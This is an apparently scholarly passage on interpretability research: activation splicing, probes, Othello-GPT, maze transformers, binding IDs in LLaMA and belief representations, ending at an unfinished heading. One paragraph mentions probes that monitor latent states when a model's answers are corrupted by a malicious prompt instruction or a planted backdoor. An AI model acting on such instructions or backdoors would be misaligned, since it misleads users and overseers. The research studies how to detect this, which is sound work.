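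The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision. In sixteen-bit arithmetic, some of those 4,000-token prompts must share their last vector, because there are more prompts than possible vectors. In practice such collisions seem very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found none. They counted two activations as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

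At most one prompt can therefore produce a given full set of activations. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the remaining difficulty is computing that prompt efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm named SipIt, which tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 small.

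This result also shows that no prompt can produce a splice with frozen later activations. In the example of the key and the coin, the inserted activations come from a text that begins "The key is in the jar", and the frozen ones after them come from a text that begins "The key is in the drawer". Each set can come only from its own text, and no prompt can begin both ways.

The same argument would exclude a state that differs from a natural one by a tiny rounding error. So if no prompt produces a state exactly, we can conclude very little about how unusual the state is for the model, or about whether the model's answer still comes from a mechanism it uses on ordinary text.

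The number of possible splices also grows quickly. Suppose a researcher records 100 runs and can exchange four parts of each state. The parts combine in 100^4, or 100 million, ways, and only 100 of these are the original runs. But if the four parts are the locations of four objects, someone could write a text for every combination, so splicing saves the work of writing and running those texts without going beyond what text can express.

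### Free input vectors and steered states

One might suspect that the layers themselves put most states out of reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that for most current transformers this is wrong. An attention layer or an MLP alone can indeed miss some outputs. But a transformer block normalises its input x, computes a contribution f from the result, and adds this to x:

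y = x + f(N(x))

The normalisation N keeps its result within a fixed distance of zero, so f(N(x)) can't be longer than some bound M. To reach a chosen y, one needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(N(x))

For every x, the right-hand side is within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the x we need. The argument also works for sequences of vectors and for stacks of blocks.

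An experimenter who can feed in arbitrary vectors can thus produce any activations in the last layer. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. This is impossible in general with prompts, because the input at each position must come from a fixed list of token vectors. The gap between prompts and states therefore comes from the discrete tokens, not from the layers. But because the input determines the activations in all the layers above it, even an arbitrary input can match a spliced state at one layer but usually not at several layers at once.

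*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely does not turn one prompt's activations into another's. The first theorem covers random steering vectors, and the second covers vectors computed from the difference between two averages. The paper then considers a vector chosen precisely to turn one prompt's activation into another's. This vector succeeds at that position, but the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token.

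They also ran SipIt on steered activations from three models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. It failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got back the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. The steered states were therefore closer to the prompt they started from than to any other prompt of the same length.

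In another test, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in front of the prompt. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began to behave much as it did under steering, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different states. They leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which matters more in practice than whether it can match the state exactly. Their theorems also don't cover models that store numbers at low precision, although a four-bit model gave similar results.

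Prompts can reach outputs much more easily than internal states. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applies control theory's idea of a reachable set to a model's outputs. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, it searched for up to 10 extra prompt tokens that would make the model predict a chosen next token. The search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time for the true next token, and at least 85 percent of the time for the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), longer control inputs make more outputs reachable. So if a model gives a certain answer in a synthesized state, some prompt can probably elicit the same answer, but it may do so in a different way.

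### Othello-GPT on impossible boards

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose at least one row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. One move can therefore alter tiles far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated legal games. It learned to predict the next move from only the names of the tiles played, such as E3 or D6, without being given the rules or shown a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate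 on unrestricted games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read each tile as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the seventh of the network's eight layers, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26 percent of the time. This showed that the board could be decoded, but not whether the network used it.

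Li and colleagues did not splice activations from another game. They synthesized new ones with the help of the probe:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game up to a chosen layer and took the activation at the last move.
2. They chose a new board that differed from the real one in a single tile, and calculated how far the probe's reading was from the new board. This distance is the loss L.
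3. They kept the probe fixed and changed the activation by gradient descent until the probe read the new board: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the size of each step.
4. They let the network compute the next layer, made the same edit there, and continued in this way to the last layer.

Repeating the edit was necessary because the network partly undid it. In one example, after a disc was flipped at the fifth layer, the probe read its original colour again at the sixth. Further edits at later layers stopped this reversal. Attention probably causes it, because the edit changes only the activation at the last move, and the next layer can still read information about the original board from the positions of all earlier moves. Editing five layers, the fourth to the eighth, worked best. Starting earlier meant editing layers that had not yet computed a reliable board, and starting later left too little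 computation for the network to act on the new board.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the new board, N, and compared them with the network's N most likely predictions. Every illegal move among the predictions counted as an error, and so did every legal move missing from them. They tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't:

| Positions | Average errors without an edit | Average errors after the edit |
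|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Because the two lists have the same length, each wrong prediction adds two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.06 errors therefore means the network got every move right in at least 97 percent of the impossible positions. For the possible positions, the figure is at least 94 percent.

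No legal game could have shown the network which moves are allowed on an impossible board, so it can't have been recalling a memorised game. It must have applied something like the rules to the edited tiles. Typing in an illegal game wouldn't allow the same test. The network accepts any list of tiles, but the rules don't define a board for an illegal list, so there would be no correct answer to compare with the network's.

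Gradient descent in this method is powerful enough that it may find an activation that satisfies the probe but changes the predictions in a way the network doesn't normally use. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) made this much less likely by replacing the optimisation with a single addition.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so each move depends on whose disc is on a tile rather than on the disc's colour. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one turn later. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction every turn, which explains why earlier linear probes did poorly. When the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent at the best layer.

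To flip a tile, they then just added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α p

where p is the direction for that tile and α sets its strength. The average error was 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 for gradient descent. A fixed direction can't be tailored to one particular game, so it has far less scope to exploit some accidental weakness of the network. Nanda and colleagues still had to make the addition at several layers, though, so the simpler method doesn't remove the conflict with the earlier positions.

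### Mazes with more connections than the model can read

No legal input produces an impossible Othello board. In the maze experiments that Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, an input for an overfull maze does exist, but one of the models can't handle it.

The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells of a small grid, in random order, with a semicolon after each. It then names a start and a target, and the transformer writes the path between them. The training mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path. Spies and colleagues studied two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 percent and 94.3 percent of mazes respectively.

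In both models, attention heads in the first layer collect the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and looked for features that indicated a particular connection. Terry has one such feature for each connection, while Stan uses two, one for the connection itself and another that is active at semicolons in general.

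Next, they switched on a missing connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed for it. They did this at every semicolon, because a missing connection has no semicolon of its own. After the edit, Stan wrote the path that the altered maze required in 35 percent of cases. But when the researchers added the same connections to the text, Stan failed, because the list was longer than those it had seen in training.

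The explanation is that the two models encode position differently. Attention alone does not track word order, so a transformer needs an extra signal for it. Stan has *learned positional embeddings*, a table with one vector for each position in the prompt, which the model adds to the vector of the token there. Training adjusts only the vectors for positions that the training texts reach, so Stan adds untrained vectors to any tokens beyond them. Terry has *rotary embeddings*, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and the same rule applies at positions beyond those in training. Of the models that Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary embeddings could handle longer lists at all.

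Each connection takes up four tokens: the two cells, the sign between them and the semicolon. Adding a connection to the text moves everything after it four positions later, including the start, the target and the path. Switching on a feature adds the connection without moving anything.

Three attention heads in Stan's first layer attend to different tokens depending on the semicolon's position. Up to about position 100, they attend to the tokens one and three places before each semicolon, which are the two cells of the connection it ends. After that, they attend to the tokens five and seven places back, which are the cells of the previous connection. A loop-free maze that joins all 25 cells of a 5-by-5 grid has 24 connections and takes up 96 tokens, so the pattern changes just beyond the length of the smaller training mazes.

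A success rate of 35 percent is modest, and the edited states were odd. The feature was active at semicolons that belonged to other connections, and if the maze already joined all its cells, the new connection also created a loop, which no training maze contained. Still, a model is unlikely to write the right path by accident when that path uses a connection missing from its prompt. The later layers must be able, at least sometimes, to plan a path in a maze that the model could not have read. Testing Stan only with text would show that it can't solve these mazes, but not that the obstacle is reading the list rather than finding the path.

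The reverse experiment, removing a connection, failed every time in Stan. The researchers first had to give Stan the longer list as text, which it could not process even before they removed anything. In general, switching features on worked better than switching them off.

### One board or many local rules

Critics suggest that such experiments may not show a single record of the board or the maze, because the network may only have a large collection of local rules that usually agree. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim analysis from 2024, supports this view for Othello-GPT. It found that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, and that successive layers often strengthen or weaken the reading of a tile. The analysis couldn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but its best guess was that the network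 has only the separate rules.

One commenter on that analysis replied that a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. A person would follow an Othello game move by move, updating the board after each one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to do the same. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out many tiles in parallel.

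Even if many separate rules fill in the tiles, later layers could still read the finished tiles as one common record, and the edits test only this reading. If each move prediction depended directly on the list of moves rather than on the tiles, changing one tile's direction should not have produced the right legal moves on the new board.

Nanda and colleagues found, however, that in the second half of a game Othello-GPT often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board becomes fully correct. With few empty tiles left, simpler cues may be enough. But when they edited tiles in that representation for 1,000 positions from this part of the game, the average error was only 0.112, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network seems to have several ways to predict moves, with the edited board overriding the others.

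The objection does weaken the conclusion that the network can recognise, or reason about, an impossible board as a whole. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through its tile, of which there are at most eight, counting each direction separately. A board can be impossible even though each of these lines also occurs in legal games, so a network that checked one line at a time should not fail on it. The low error is good evidence that familiar parts keep working in new combinations, but it isn't evidence that the network can assess the whole board.

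A study of Sudoku suggests that one board and a heap of rules are not the only possibilities. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5 percent of new ones. Probes for the digit in each cell, which should work if the model stores the grid as a person sees it, never exceeded 80 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained 243 probes, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, to detect whether that digit was already present there. In the middle layers, these probes were always right.

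This way of storing the puzzle suits the rules, which allow a digit in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. The three answers together therefore determine whether a move is allowed. The probes for single cells did worse because these answers don't determine which digit a filled cell contains.

To find out whether the network uses this record, Kniazev and Fijalkow made a true splice. They took 300 unfinished grids and, for each, the state one step later, when the network had just placed a digit. From the later state they copied only three components into the earlier one, those for the new digit in its row, its column and its box:

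x′ = x₁ + Σ (w · x₂ − w · x₁) w

Here x₁ and x₂ are the earlier and later activations, and the sum runs over the three unit-length probe directions w. The formula resembles the one for distributed alignment search, but the directions come from probes rather than from training on the desired outputs.

If the network uses these directions, it should now treat the digit as already placed and choose a different move. Its top prediction changed in 99 percent of cases. That alone is weak evidence, but with the splice at the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new predictions were valid moves on the original grid. This is stronger evidence, because the network mostly chose another sensible placement instead of breaking down. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one patching procedure, and they studied only one size of model.

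This network represents the puzzle in separate parts, which are facts about rows, columns and boxes. An experimenter who exchanged single cells would therefore probably be exchanging the wrong units.

These parts also make it possible to build states stranger than any impossible Othello position. An Othello position that no game leads to still describes a board, with each tile either empty or holding one disc. In the Sudoku network, an experimenter could set the components so that 5 is present in the first row but absent from all nine columns. No grid, legal or illegal, fits this description, because a 5 in the first row has to be in some column. Kniazev and Fijalkow avoided such contradictions by copying the components for the row, column and box together.

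## Splicing facts about people and things

Othello-GPT has a fixed set of tiles, so training can give each tile its own direction in the activations. A story has no fixed set of slots. It can introduce two people or twenty, in combinations the model has never seen, and the model has to record what belongs to whom while it reads. Feng and Steinhardt study texts like this one:

"Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand."

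The model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. A list of the people and countries mentioned isn't enough, because swapping the two countries in the text would give the same list. The problem of representing which person goes with which country is called the *binding problem*. The pairing is new in each text, so it can't be in the weights and must be somewhere in the activations.

The model could keep track of which person goes with which country in several ways. When it processes "France", attention gives it access to "Alice", so the activation at "France" could contain a direct record of the name. The model could also store no pairing and rely on word positions, taking the first country after the name. Or it could attach one label to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand". All of these would produce right answers on ordinary text, but different answers after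 a splice.

### Binding IDs and their predictions

Feng and Steinhardt propose that models use labels, which they call *binding IDs*. The k-th pair gets the label k, whatever it contains, and the model stores the label at both of the pair's words. The activation at a word is then

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where a is the content ("France", say), f(a) is a vector for that content and b(k) is a vector for the label. Names and countries have their own versions of f and b. Counting from 0, the example gives

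Alice: f(Alice) + b(0)
France: f(France) + b(0)
Bob: f(Bob) + b(1)
Thailand: f(Thailand) + b(1)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's activation, takes its label, and retrieves the country with the matching label.

Two predictions follow, and neither depends on the formula using addition. *Factorizability* means that if an experimenter replaces the first country's activation with the first country's activation from another text, the model will place Alice in the new country and leave Bob where he was. *Position independence* means that moving the activations to other positions in the text won't change the answers, because the model matches labels rather than positions.

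### Exchanging a name, a country or both

The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023, and 100 contexts with two pairs each. Each name and country was a single token. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations at every layer and froze everything after them. For names, they also copied the activation at the next token, which contained some of the binding information.

Suppose the source text puts Carol in the capital of Japan and someone else in the capital of Egypt. If the activations are factorizable, the model should answer as follows:

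| Copied from the source | Where does Alice live? | Where does Carol live? | Where does Bob live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Paris | no clear answer | Bangkok |
| "Japan" over "France" | Tokyo | no clear answer | Bangkok |
| "Carol" over "Alice" | no clear answer | Paris | Bangkok |
| Both | no clear answer | Tokyo | Bangkok |

The measured probabilities followed this pattern. After the double splice, when asked about the person who was no longer in the record, the model gave each candidate city about the same probability.

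The splice of "Japan" alone is the most informative because neither text mentions Tokyo. The model had to work out the capital from the country, so its later layers processed the inserted activation as they would an ordinary mention of Japan.

This result is evidence against a direct record of the person in the country's activation. If the model relied on a trace of "Carol" in the activation at "Japan", we would not expect it to give Tokyo as Alice's city. But the result is compatible with binding by position, because the "Japan" activation came from the first country's position and went into the same position.

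### Moving activations to other positions

LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, which apply position only when a layer compares queries with keys. An experimenter can therefore rotate a stored key as if its word were at a different position, without changing the activation. The experimenter can even give two words the same position, which is impossible with any prompt.

Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names one position at a time until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. If position determined the binding, the answers should have switched completely by the end. Moving the names changed almost nothing, while moving a country to a later position gradually made it somewhat more probable, no matter whom the question was about.

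They treat this effect as a bias, since rotary embeddings tend to favour nearby tokens. To correct for it, they subtract the median score that the first or second country receives over all questions. The correction seems fair because it doesn't use the right answers, so it can't add a pairing that the activations lack.

### Changing the label and nothing else

Copying "Japan" moves the content, the label and anything else that the activation contains. A more precise test changes only the label. Take the difference between the activations at the second and first countries of a text:

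Γ(Thailand, 1) − Γ(France, 0) = f(Thailand) − f(France) + b(1) − b(0)

Over many texts with randomly chosen countries, the content terms cancel on average, and what remains is

Δ = b(1) − b(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ from 500 samples. They then added it to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second, which should give "France" Bob's label and "Thailand" Alice's. They did the same with the names, and then with both at once, which should restore the original pairs. As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of the same length. The table shows accuracy as judged by the original text:

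| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person | The same with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

The score compares only the two candidates in the text, so a model with scrambled activations would get about half the questions right. An accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city.

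This is stronger evidence for labels than the earlier splices, for two reasons. First, no content moves, because the activation at "France" still represents France, and Δ is an average over hundreds of texts, so it can't carry a particular answer. Second, the changes cancel. If exchanging the countries' labels had merely damaged the state, exchanging the names' labels as well should have damaged it further, but it brought the accuracy back. One weakness of the test is that mean-difference patches can push activations outside the natural distribution.

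It also doesn't establish what the label is, because Δ contains everything that differs on average between a first and a second country, including their order.

The model can apparently also use labels it has never produced, as long as they are far enough apart to distinguish. Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs to obtain two difference vectors, which span a plane. They then erased the labels in a two-pair text, which reduced accuracy to chance, and gave the pairs new labels from points on this plane. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two points were close together and was high when they were far apart, including at points well outside the region of the original labels.

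### A task in which the mechanism is absent

Nothing in the architecture forces a model to use labels, and in one task Feng and Steinhardt found a direct record instead. The model had to classify a film review by giving the letter of the right option, with the options listed before the review:

- Base text: "C: Negative", then "A: Positive"
- Source text: "A: Negative", then "C: Positive"

Feng and Steinhardt copied only the activations at the end of each option, on the last piece of the word and the space after it. These tokens are identical in the two texts, and "Negative" comes first in both. After the copy, the model switched almost completely to the letters of the source text. If the activations had contained only the content and a binding ID, nothing should have changed, so the activations at the end of "Negative" must have contained the letter itself. They call this *direct binding*.

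LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task, so the experiment used Tulu-13B, a smaller model trained to follow instructions. The different result could therefore come from the model rather than the task. The task seems the more likely cause, because later work found binding labels in the closely related Tulu-2-13B.

### Labels that encode order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, give evidence that the label is largely a position in a list. Their texts each pair seven objects with seven boxes. One begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and goes on to place a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in the other boxes. The prompt ends with "Box Z contains the", and the model should continue with "coffee".

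Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box's name in the final question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the value along one direction followed the order in which the boxes had appeared. They call this value the *ordering ID*.

They then moved the activation for Box Z along it in equal steps. One step changed the answer to "stone" and two steps to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the next item, "coat". Four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain that the repetition occurs because each item occupies a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Averaged over many texts, each item's score peaked at about the right number of steps.

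An order code is compatible with position independence because order is different from token position. Putting "I will find out that" in front of the text moves every box to a later position but keeps the boxes in the same order. Dai and colleagues varied the length of such openings and found almost no correlation between length and the ordering ID. The model appears to compute the order as it processes the text and store it in the activations, so moving an activation afterwards doesn't change the order it encodes.

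The order code also seems to exist without any binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that they mentioned an apple and a box without saying that one was in the other. The ordering IDs of apple and box still matched nearly as well as before. So the model numbers things as they appear, and uses the numbers to match pairs when a question requires it. Other researchers have found that models also use ordering IDs to track the beliefs of characters in a story.

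Unlike Feng and Steinhardt, Dai and colleagues changed the box's name in the question, not the record of the text, and they list this as a limitation. Their results show that the model can use an order code to look something up, but not how the text's activations store that code.

### Reading propositions from the activations

If bound words share a label, a researcher should be able to read whole facts from the activations, not just separate words. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a tool that does this. The tool must detect whether two activations have matching labels, so it needs the *binding subspace*, the small set of directions in which the labels lie.

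One could search for this subspace with labelled examples, as distributed alignment search does. But that would capture only the labels that occur in those examples. Feng and colleagues instead tested how the model responds to small changes in every direction:

1. They took a text with two pairs and erased the labels, by moving both names' labels to the midpoint between them and doing the same for the countries. The model could then only guess, with a probability of 0.5 for the right answer.
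2. They considered a small change x to the first name (and −x to the second) together with a small change y to the first country (and −y to the second).
3. They defined F(x, y) as the average probability of the right answer after these changes. It rises above 0.5 only if x and y act as matching labels.
4. They computed the matrix H of mixed second derivatives of F, which shows which pairs of directions restore the binding, and kept its strongest directions.

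They checked the result by exchanging only the parts of two names' activations that lie in the subspace, so that each name kept its content and received the other's label. The exchange worked in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed H from texts with two.

The *propositional probes* combine this subspace with simple probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. When one of these probes detects a value, such as "Laos", the method compares that activation with the activation at each name and chooses the name with the most similar label. The output is a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on texts made from simple templates and tested them on versions that another model had rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The probes scored within 10 percent of what the researchers got by asking the model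 directly.

They also tested cases in which the model's answers contradicted the text because of a malicious instruction in the prompt, a backdoor planted in training, or a gender stereotype. The propositions matched the text better than the answers did. So when a splice fails to change an answer, it may still have changed the record as intended, and some later step may not have used the record.

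### Twenty pairs instead of two

A label that encodes order works well if the model can tell positions in the list apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that telling them apart becomes difficult as the list grows. The study covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and texts with 3 to 20 groups of bound items.

Their experiment patches the last token of the prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. By then, this activation contains whatever the model will use to find the answer in the text. The two texts differ in such a way that each kind of pointer leads to a different item:

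- Base text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| "the second pair" (positional mechanism) | jam |
| "the pair with Ann" (lexical mechanism) | ale |
| "the item pie" (reflexive mechanism) | pie |
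| nothing relevant | tea |

"Positional" here refers to a pair's place in the list, as in the ordering ID, and not to its token position.

The *reflexive mechanism* is useful because attention lets a token's activation draw only on that token and earlier ones. To answer "Who loves tea?" with the lexical mechanism, the model would need the activation at "Tim" to contain "tea", which is impossible because "tea" comes later. But the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can follow.

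"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the result would look the same if the patch carried the answer itself instead of a pointer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which the base text does not mention. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model give the source's answer, as expected if the patch carried a pointer, because the base text had no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the earlier activation contained a pointer and the later one contained the answer.

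With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined Gemma-2-2B's answers almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of them in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the positional signal was only approximate there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave sharper signals in the middle. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the requested item came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

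Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula. Let p, l and r be the places in the list indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. The score of the item at place i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, and each bracket is 1 if the equation in it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights and the width σ come from fitting the formula to the results of the patching experiments. The fitted curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle.

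The formula's answer probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap. A formula that used only a precise place in the list scored 0.44, because it assigns all the probability to one position and is often wrong. Giving every item the same probability scored 0.50. The full formula uses a bell curve to blur the positional signal, and replacing that curve with a precise position lowered its score to about 0.85.

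The high agreement is good evidence that these signals are the main ones, but it applies to averages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the formula to some of these averages. The formula could predict the other averages well and still miss much of what happens in a single text.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports the division using a different method. It separates an order signal from a lexical signal in attention's queries and keys, and finds that each signal forms clear clusters in which queries and keys line up.

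### Several facts about each person

In most of these texts, each person has one attribute. Real descriptions give each person several, so a label for the person isn't enough to pick out the right attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on texts that say, for example, where Sean and Jose were born and where each lives now. They numbered the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them, then trained a regression to predict both numbers from the activation at each attribute. A few directions in the middle layers were enough to recover both numbers almost perfectly. When plotted, the activations formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

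To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across it and asked by analogy what goes with Jose if Sean goes with Perm. "Berlin" scored highest when its activation lay in the cell for Jose and current home, and its score fell as they moved the activation away from that cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

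The grid suggests that a model can store many facts as separate combinations of two labels. But two findings suggest that the labels aren't fully independent of content. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, lay close together on the grid. The grid for texts about one subject also didn't fit texts about another until Dai and colleagues shifted it by a correction vector. So an experimenter who transfers a label between unlike texts may move some of the subject matter with it.

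Whether a network learns labels seems to depend more on varied training data than on the transformer architecture. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens and new pairings each time, and then exchanged the labels by the mean-difference method. When any token could serve as either an entity or an attribute in training, the exchange switched the answer every time. When each token had only one of these roles in training and the test reversed them, the exchange switched the answer only 44 percent of the time. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the rate was 23 percent. A network without attention also reached 100 percent under good conditions. Presumably, a network that sees few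 combinations can succeed by learning facts about particular words.

### How cleanly the parts exchange

Factorizability holds well across a fair range of templates when there are two or three pairs and the attributes are short. Feng and Steinhardt got similar results when the text named both people before both countries, said who liked which food, or gave the colours of shapes. Labels also transferred between templates. In texts about capitals with three pairs, replacing the labels with ones from the same template gave an accuracy of 0.88. Labels from the template that named both people first gave 0.87, those from foods 0.80, and those from shapes 0.71, while random vectors gave 0.31, about chance. The exchanges also worked better in larger models.

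They found the same pattern when each fact had three parts, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the question supplied any two of them. Spliced facts could also serve as premises. In one task, the text said that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B answered about three quarters of these questions correctly. When they exchanged the countries' labels, accuracy as judged by the original text fell to between 25 and 28 percent, roughly what a complete swap would give. Accuracy recovered when they exchanged the names' labels as well. Because the model can reason from the new combination, the representation is to some extent compositional as well as modular.

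Long attributes were harder to exchange. When the text gave each person a one-sentence biography and the model had to infer the occupation, Feng and Steinhardt could exchange the names but not the biographies. They had replaced the activations at only the first token of each biography, but the information was spread over many tokens. The failure therefore reflects their splicing method more than how the model stores the information.

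The exchange is less clean in long lists because of how the model stores the pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a text with a pen in box A and a ball in box Q, and a second text with the contents swapped. They copied the activations at "A" and "Q" from the second text over those at the same words in the first. The box names and their order were the same in both texts, so pure binding IDs would predict no change. But the model answered with the second text's pairings about as often as the lexical mechanism had decided the answer in the main experiment. An attribute's activation therefore contains information about its partner, as in direct binding.

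This is hard to see in short lists, because every pair is near the beginning or the end, where the order signal is strong. In Feng and Steinhardt's label exchange, any trace of "Alice" at "France" stayed where it was, and the new label still determined the answer almost every time. An experimenter who copies one attribute in the middle of a list of twenty should expect a blurred order signal and a trace of the old partner, and the model's answer would depend on which has the stronger effect.

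The number of items matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of the longest, the results changed little. Varying the wording also made little difference. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the order signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Nearly all of these texts describe a fixed situation, in which a label can stay where the model first put it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies texts that describe swapping the contents of two boxes, so the model has to change a pairing it has already stored. Its experiments cover a single swap of one-token objects, and its tests of the labels rely on mean differences, which could miss part of the mechanism if the model stores the binding non-linearly.

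## Splicing what characters believe

In the texts so far, each thing had one value for each property. Bob lived in one country, and the coin was in one jar. A story about a mistaken person can require two values for the same property. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children can attribute false beliefs to others, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket. Anyone who follows the story has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

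False belief is a hard test of modularity because the story links the marble to two locations, where Sally thinks it is and where it really is. A label that binds "marble" to a location therefore doesn't determine the answer. If the model's representation is modular, an experimenter should be able to change the location it represents as Sally's belief without changing the one it represents as real.

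*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these probes decoded a character's belief separately from the true state of the world, and steering along their directions changed the model's performance. But the probes don't show how the model finds the right value to answer a question.

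### Pointers, addresses and payloads

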